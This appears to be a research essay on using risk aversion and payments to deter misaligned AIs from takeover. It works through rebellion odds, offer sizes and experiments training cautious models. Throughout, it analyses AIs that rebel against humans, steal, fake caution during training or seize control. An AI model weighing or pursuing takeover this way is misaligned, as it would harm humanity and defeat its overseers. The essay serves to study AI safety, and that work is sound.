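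Tarsney's second main result is a proof that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which of them an agent is more likely to choose when we know nothing about its goals. This limits what his first result can predict. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the agent assigns a utility of 1 to those it likes and 0 to those it dislikes. One position lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. If the agent likes two of the outcomes, the first position gives it an expected utility of 1 and the second 0.8. If it likes only one, the first gives it 0.5 and the second 0.6.

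An agent whose CARA utility is already close to its upper bound resembles the agent with a single outcome to avoid. Its caution changes which kind of power it wants, because it would gain little from a larger fortune but could still value the power to protect what it has.

### When the grab becomes nearly safe

Tarsney thinks the case for convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Most agents that maximise expected utility would find such power tempting, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. If even the most powerful agents can't hope for that much power, he thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about how they will behave.

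Risk aversion can't deter an agent from a grab that carries almost no risk. In the running example, every version with finite break-even odds accepts the gamble once success is likely enough, including the CARA components that require a 99.3% chance of success. Forethought similarly acknowledges that its proposal to pay risk-averse AIs to cooperate won't work for an AI powerful enough to rebel with near-certain success. Forethought hopes to influence earlier systems, whose rebellions could fail. One reader worried that cautious AIs would stop making the failed attempts that might have warned people, and would rebel only when it was too late to respond. The reply was that an AI could accept payment for revealing evidence that it or others were misaligned, giving a similar warning without the damage.

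Steady accumulation may make a grab for power safer, but it also gives the agent more to lose. Suppose the world contains 1,000 units of resources, and a successful grab wins all of them while a failed one leaves the agent with one. If the agent's chance of success equals its share of the total, a logarithmic agent with between 2 and 999 units never attempts the grab. With 500 units, it would have a 50% chance of success but need a 90% chance to justify the attempt. An agent that adds linear components would be almost indifferent between trying and not trying, however many units it held.

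But a larger side may have a more than proportional advantage. If the odds of success are the square of the ratio between the agent's resources and everyone else's, an agent with three-quarters of the total has odds of nine to one. The adding agent would then attempt the grab once it had about half of the total. The logarithmic agent would wait until it had about 88%, when its chance of success would be just over 98%. It could reach 88% without taking any gamble it considered reckless, and the grab would then gain it only the remaining 12%.

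## Risk aversion as a safeguard against AI takeover

An agent that maximises the expected logarithm is cautious because of how it combines its objectives. In Forethought's proposal in *Risk-Averse AIs*, the caution comes instead from the AI's utility over wealth. The AI may have one objective or several, as long as each extra dollar adds less to its utility than the one before. A modest payment can then be worth nearly as much to it as the whole universe.

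The payment is essential because a misaligned AI that gets nothing for cooperating has nothing to lose, so it may try to rebel at almost any odds of success, however risk-averse it is. In the running example, the steady plan's 11 units gave the agent something to lose. Forethought wants humans to give AIs a similar stake by paying them for their work and, after some vetting, letting them spend the money as they like.

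### The price of cooperation

Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and a failed attempt would leave it with nothing. If its utility is linear in resources, rebellion is worth half the universe to it. To prevent rebellion, humans would have to offer more than half, or 98% if the AI thought there was only a 51% chance that they would keep their word. Forethought points out that such a payment would give away most of what humans wanted to protect and leave the AI well placed to seize the rest. The AI also probably wouldn't believe the offer.

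Now give the AI CARA utility, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), with wealth in dollars. Its utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5, whatever the prize. If humans promise x dollars and the AI puts the chance of payment at 51%, it prefers to cooperate when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This holds once x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393 (Forethought gives $394). That amount is the present value of all future payments, equivalent to about ten cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year.

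With α = 0.000001, the required offer is 10,000 times larger, about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be affordable, since a day's work from a superintelligent AI would be worth much more. It recommends paying well above the minimum, partly in case humans misjudge how cautious the AI is, and partly because AIs may have interests that matter morally.

More generally, let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning and q its estimate of the chance that humans pay. For an arbitrarily large prize, the required offer is

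x = (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p))

| Chance of successful rebellion | Chance of payment | Required offer (α = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 90% | 95% | $294 |
| 99% | 99.5% | $529 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | no offer is enough |

The last row shows the plan's main limitation. The AI's break-even chance of success is q(1 − e^(−αx)), which can't exceed q, the AI's probability of being paid, no matter how much humans promise. An offer can therefore deter an AI that is nearly sure of winning only if the AI is even surer of payment, which is why the plan can't restrain the most powerful AIs.

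How much this matters depends on how easy takeover would be. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on assuming that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. If that assumption is false, an AI faces much more complicated trade-offs, and a payment could affect its choice. Forethought adds that even an AI that will become extremely powerful may be less confident earlier in training, when any apparent opportunity to take over might be a test.

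The AI's trust in humans is therefore as important as its risk aversion. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and users may make it false offers, so it has reason to be suspicious. Forethought mainly proposes paying AIs what they are promised, starting in training, and building a public record of kept promises. It also suggests communication channels in which nobody ever makes a fake offer. Small payments make offers more credible, because a capable AI will realise that humans can easily afford them.

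The same arithmetic makes the AI hard for outsiders to bribe. If it thinks its developers are 51% likely to pay it $394 and an outsider is 50% likely to pay what they offer, it will turn down the outsider, even if the offer is the whole universe.

### Why constant absolute risk aversion?

The main alternative to CARA is constant relative risk aversion, the family of utility functions that includes the logarithm and −1/w. Forethought's first objection is that an AI with such a utility function might cooperate only for an enormous payment. Suppose a successful rebellion would bring the AI 10²⁰ dollars, while a failed rebellion or a broken promise of payment would leave it with $1. If the rebellion had a 50% chance of success and the promise a 51% chance of being kept, an AI with logarithmic utility would have to be offered about 41% of the prize not to rebel. Even with a 90% chance of payment,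 it would have to be offered about $129 billion, compared with $81 for the CARA AI.

Some members of the family do have a ceiling. An AI with utility −1/w can never get above zero, so a finite offer is enough however large the prize. But it becomes bolder as it gets richer. At the same probabilities of 50% and 51%, its price is 50 times whatever it would have left after a failure, so it would want $50 if it had $1 left and $50 million if it had $1 million left. The CARA AI's price is $393 in both cases.

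A CARA AI would also be much slower to build up power in steps. With α = 0.01, once it had a little over $510, it would refuse the next doubling step even at a 99% chance of success, whereas the logarithmic agent kept accepting these steps.

The choices of an agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) don't depend on its existing wealth, so trainers can tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns or expects to earn. Under any other kind of risk aversion, the choice to reward would change with those beliefs.

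The remaining reason is stability under reflection. An intelligent AI might reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought agrees that this preference seems unwise but can't see what would push the AI to give it up. CARA satisfies the axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit the AI through a series of trades that it accepts one by one. The AI's resistance to repeated gambles also holds when many copies of it each take an independent gamble.

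This argument seems right, but coherence removes only one motive for changing a preference. Copies that share a single gamble become bolder, as shown earlier for pooled pay. Paying every copy, as Forethought advises, handles this case. A thousand copies that pooled everything would need $393,000 in total, or $393 each.

More risk aversion isn't always safer. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α = 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of about 0.50 and theft about 0.09. Above α = 0.072, the AI steals. The first $10 then provides most of the utility it could get from any amount, so the chance of getting something matters more than the amount.

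### Teaching caution with small bets

Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, and they can't afford to train it with enormous prizes. So they have to teach it caution in small gambles and hope it stays cautious in very large ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a benchmark in which a model chooses between gambles. In one question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and can take either an 86% chance of winning $28,000 or a 78% chance of winning $890,000. If the gamble fails, it loses all its money. The larger gamble gains about $679,000 on average and the smaller about $14,000. An agent with α = 0.01 still takes the smaller one, because it leaves the agent with nothing 14% of the time instead of 22%.

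The researchers used several methods to make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, choose cautiously when the stakes were low. They then tested it on stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

| Method | Rate of choosing the safe "Cooperate" option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on worked answers | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options tie | about 70% |
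| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk aversion" signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Similar effects appeared in larger and smaller Qwen models, and in models from the Gemma and Llama families. Going from 2% to 70% is a large change for so little training, but a safeguard needs to work almost every time. If the failures were independent, an AI facing four such choices would have about a 75% chance of departing from the safe option at least once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. A separate reward model, trained to score answers, ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives in 99.6% of pairs, so recognising a cautious answer seems easier than choosing one.

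Another possibility is that the models learned the format of the questions instead of a general attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to avoid this by describing the attitude in words. They wrote 12 versions of a "constitution", a short list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. A frozen copy of each model was given the constitution and assessed the answers of a second copy that did not have it. Training then pushed the second copy towards the answers the first would have given. The practice questions covered 960 open-ended situations, with no menus of numbered options and stated probabilities.

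The researchers trained four models with between 9 billion and 31 billion parameters. On the original benchmark, the two Gemma models learned the character almost completely, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, for example by placing the decision inside a longer task or requiring the model to act through a software tool, the best Qwen versions made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the benchmark's own questions. When given no menu of options, those models often filled in their usual template and put the whole budget on the gamble. But on the Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

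All four models did better when given a description of the kind of agent they are than when given procedures to follow, and adding worked examples usually made the results worse. As a side effect, the training strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. It also made the largest Gemma model too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference. Measures of power-seeking changed only modestly.

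Forethought hopes that risk aversion is also quick to learn. It cites *Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, in which one pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse when asked. Speed matters because an AI that understood its training and had long-term goals before it learned caution might fake the caution its developers wanted. But risk aversion learned from so few examples may be equally easy to undo.

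In all these experiments, the models answered questions about imaginary money. Forethought proposes making real payments as part of ordinary reinforcement learning. At each step, the developers pay the AI just enough to raise its CARA utility by a fixed multiple of its reward. If α = 0.01 and each unit of reward adds 0.1 to utility, the first unit earns the AI $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth about $69, because a richer AI needs more money for the same increase in utility. A tenth unit would require an infinite payment, so the developers have to cap the rewards. Expected CARA utility then rises in proportion to expected reward, so maximising one also maximises the other.

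The method needs tasks with more than two possible results. If an AI can only pass or fail, it will maximise its chance of passing whatever its attitude to risk. Forethought suggests letting the AI bet on its own success in such cases.

### How cautious are current models?

Recent measurements suggest that developers shouldn't expect the right kind of caution to appear by itself. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49, which counts as perfect risk neutrality on their scale. The researchers suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the gamble's average payoff and compare it with the sure amount.

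The results changed when the stakes were in dollars. Each gamble now paid either half or one and a half times its average value, with even odds, and the average ranged from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the average. For comparison, it includes a logarithmic agent and a CARA agent with no other wealth.

| | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
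|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Logarithmic agent | 13% | 13% |
| CARA agent, α = 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

All four models grow more cautious as the stakes rise, but far too slowly to resemble the CARA agent. At $10 million, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 are about as cautious as a logarithmic agent. If they were no more cautious than that when a takeover was at stake, paying them to cooperate could require a large share of the universe.

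These were hypothetical choices with even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that they may not predict what a model does when it can act. In one variation, the researchers told models that their tokens would determine how many extra processors they or another AI received, or how strongly developers steered them towards helpfulness. Most models that responded became more cautious, and GPT-5.6 didn't respond at all. Opus 5's certainty equivalent also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time, while the other three frontier models in that test didn't move.

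Safety training may push models towards caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest systematically increased their risk aversion. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models playing a poker-like game took fewer risks as the cost of playing rose, though by very different amounts. None of these findings is evidence that the models' utility has a ceiling, the property that makes Forethought's payments so cheap.

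### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that cautious AIs wouldn't make the early, failed takeover attempts that could warn people. In a discussion of Forethought's proposal, one commenter doubted that paying for evidence of misalignment could replace such warnings, since people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complicated laboratory evidence obtained through a deal. The commenter seems right about public opinion, but relying on failed takeovers means accepting the damage they do. One possibility raised in the discussion is to keep some risk-neutral AIs for experiments.

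Another reader asked whether paying for confessions would reward AIs for being misaligned, much as paying workers to renounce a banned party would encourage them to join it. Forethought replied that developers might pay the AI before any confession, giving it $1,000 to spend and learning about its goals from what it buys.

A more practical objection is that useful work often involves risk. An AI that runs a large company can't treat a loss of a few hundred dollars as a disaster. Forethought replies that the AI needs to be cautious only about its own wealth. Hedge funds already use bonuses to make cautious traders take risks with the fund's money, and developers could pay an AI similarly.

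Paying a misaligned AI might even make it more useful. Suppose doing a safety task properly would lower its chance of successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe in return, while a risk-averse AI with α = 0.01 would demand $1.99.

This reply is weaker if the AI cares about outcomes in the world and is cautious about those too. An AI that valued only human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it carried a tiny risk of a terrible future. Forethought admits that such an AI might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. It therefore advises against combining CARA with unconstrained welfare maximisation and thinks caution fits better with following instructions within limits.

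A cautious AI might also seize control because it dislikes uncertainty, since humans in charge could do something it considers catastrophic. Forethought responds that a payment can soften a catastrophe as well as reward cooperation. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that a successful takeover would prevent. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, rebelling leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe without payment. Cooperating leaves the full 20% chance of catastrophe, but if the AI has a 51% chance of being paid, the chance of catastrophe without payment is only 9.8%. For an AI that cares about misaligned goals of its own, $394 spent on those goals is just enough to make cooperating better than rebelling.

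Ordinary uncertainty about the long-run future makes even less difference. With CARA utility, an independent source of uncertainty multiplies every outcome's shortfall from the utility ceiling by the same factor. A successful takeover might escape this uncertainty, but the AI would gain very little because the shortfall after success is already close to zero. In Forethought's example, where success is worth the equivalent of $1,000, the required payment rises from $392.95 to at most $393.18.

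Both answers assume that payment is more likely than a successful takeover. An AI that was confident of winning and saw humans as its main source of uncertainty would have an extra reason to rebel.

The hardest objection is still that the training may not generalise. An ambitious AI could give cautious answers during training and rebel later. Forethought argues that caution is a larger target than full alignment, because developers don't have to get the AI's goals right. An AI that wants paperclips is safe enough if it is sufficiently cautious about the resources it would use to make them. This is a reason to expect more success than with other alignment targets, but it doesn't show that success is likely. Caution might also spread too far. One commenter worried that a scheming AI trained to avoid risk would be wary of any deal with humans, including the one meant to keep it peaceful.

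### Multiplying the objectives of a risk-averse AI

Suppose the AI has two components that share its wealth equally and each have their zero point at no resources. A successful rebellion would bring 10²⁰ dollars, and a failed one or a broken promise would leave each component with $1. The chance that a rebellion succeeds is again 50%, and the chance that humans pay is again 51%. The table shows what humans would have to offer the composite under each rule. The last column gives the value of α above which the composite would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of $394.

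| Rule | Offer, linear components | Offer, CARA components (α = 0.01) | Steals when α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 98% of the prize | $786 | 0.14 |
| Product of expectations | 98% of the prize | $786 | 0.14 |
| Expected logarithm | 41% of the prize | $488 | 0.04 |
| Expected product | 99% of the prize | $922 | 0.22 |

If the components are linear, no way of multiplying them produces an AI that would accept a small share of resources instead of trying to take over. Even an AI that maximizes the expected logarithm, which turned down the one-in-five gamble on power in the running example, would require two-fifths of the universe.

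With CARA components, the choice of rule changes the offer by less than a factor of two. All four rules also share the most important condition, which is that no offer is enough if success is more likely than payment.

Using the expected logarithm would give up some of CARA's advantages. It lowers the required offer but makes small, safe thefts tempting at a much lower α. It also makes the AI's choices depend on its wealth again, so trainers would need to know how much the AI thought it owned. If each component kept $100 after a failure instead of $1, the required offer would rise from $488 to $743, while under the weighted sum it would stay at $786.

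Multiplying an AI's objectives could help if training made only some of them risk-averse. Forethought raises this possibility of partial risk aversion when explaining why developers should pay in real resources. Developers could train an AI to be risk-averse about points that they control, but it might also want paperclips and be risk-neutral about those. Suppose such an AI has one CARA component with α = 0.01 and one linear component, and humans offer $1,000 with a 90% chance of payment. Under a weighted sum, the linear component's enormous stake outweighs the CARA component and the AI rebels. It still rebels if it instead maximizes the product of the two expected utilities, with each utility set to zero at no resources.

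If each component's zero point is the utility it expects from cooperation, the cautious component has a veto. It expects a utility of 0.89 from its half of the payment, so it blocks any rebellion with less than an 89% chance of success, however much the other component could gain. The safeguard would then work even if some of the objectives were not cautious.

A designer who writes out an agent's objectives can give one of them a veto, but it is much less clear how to do this in a language model, whose objectives emerge from training. Zhang et al. and Dhoot et al. trained their models towards a single utility function over wealth, so their results don't show whether a model could learn to let its most cautious objective overrule the others.
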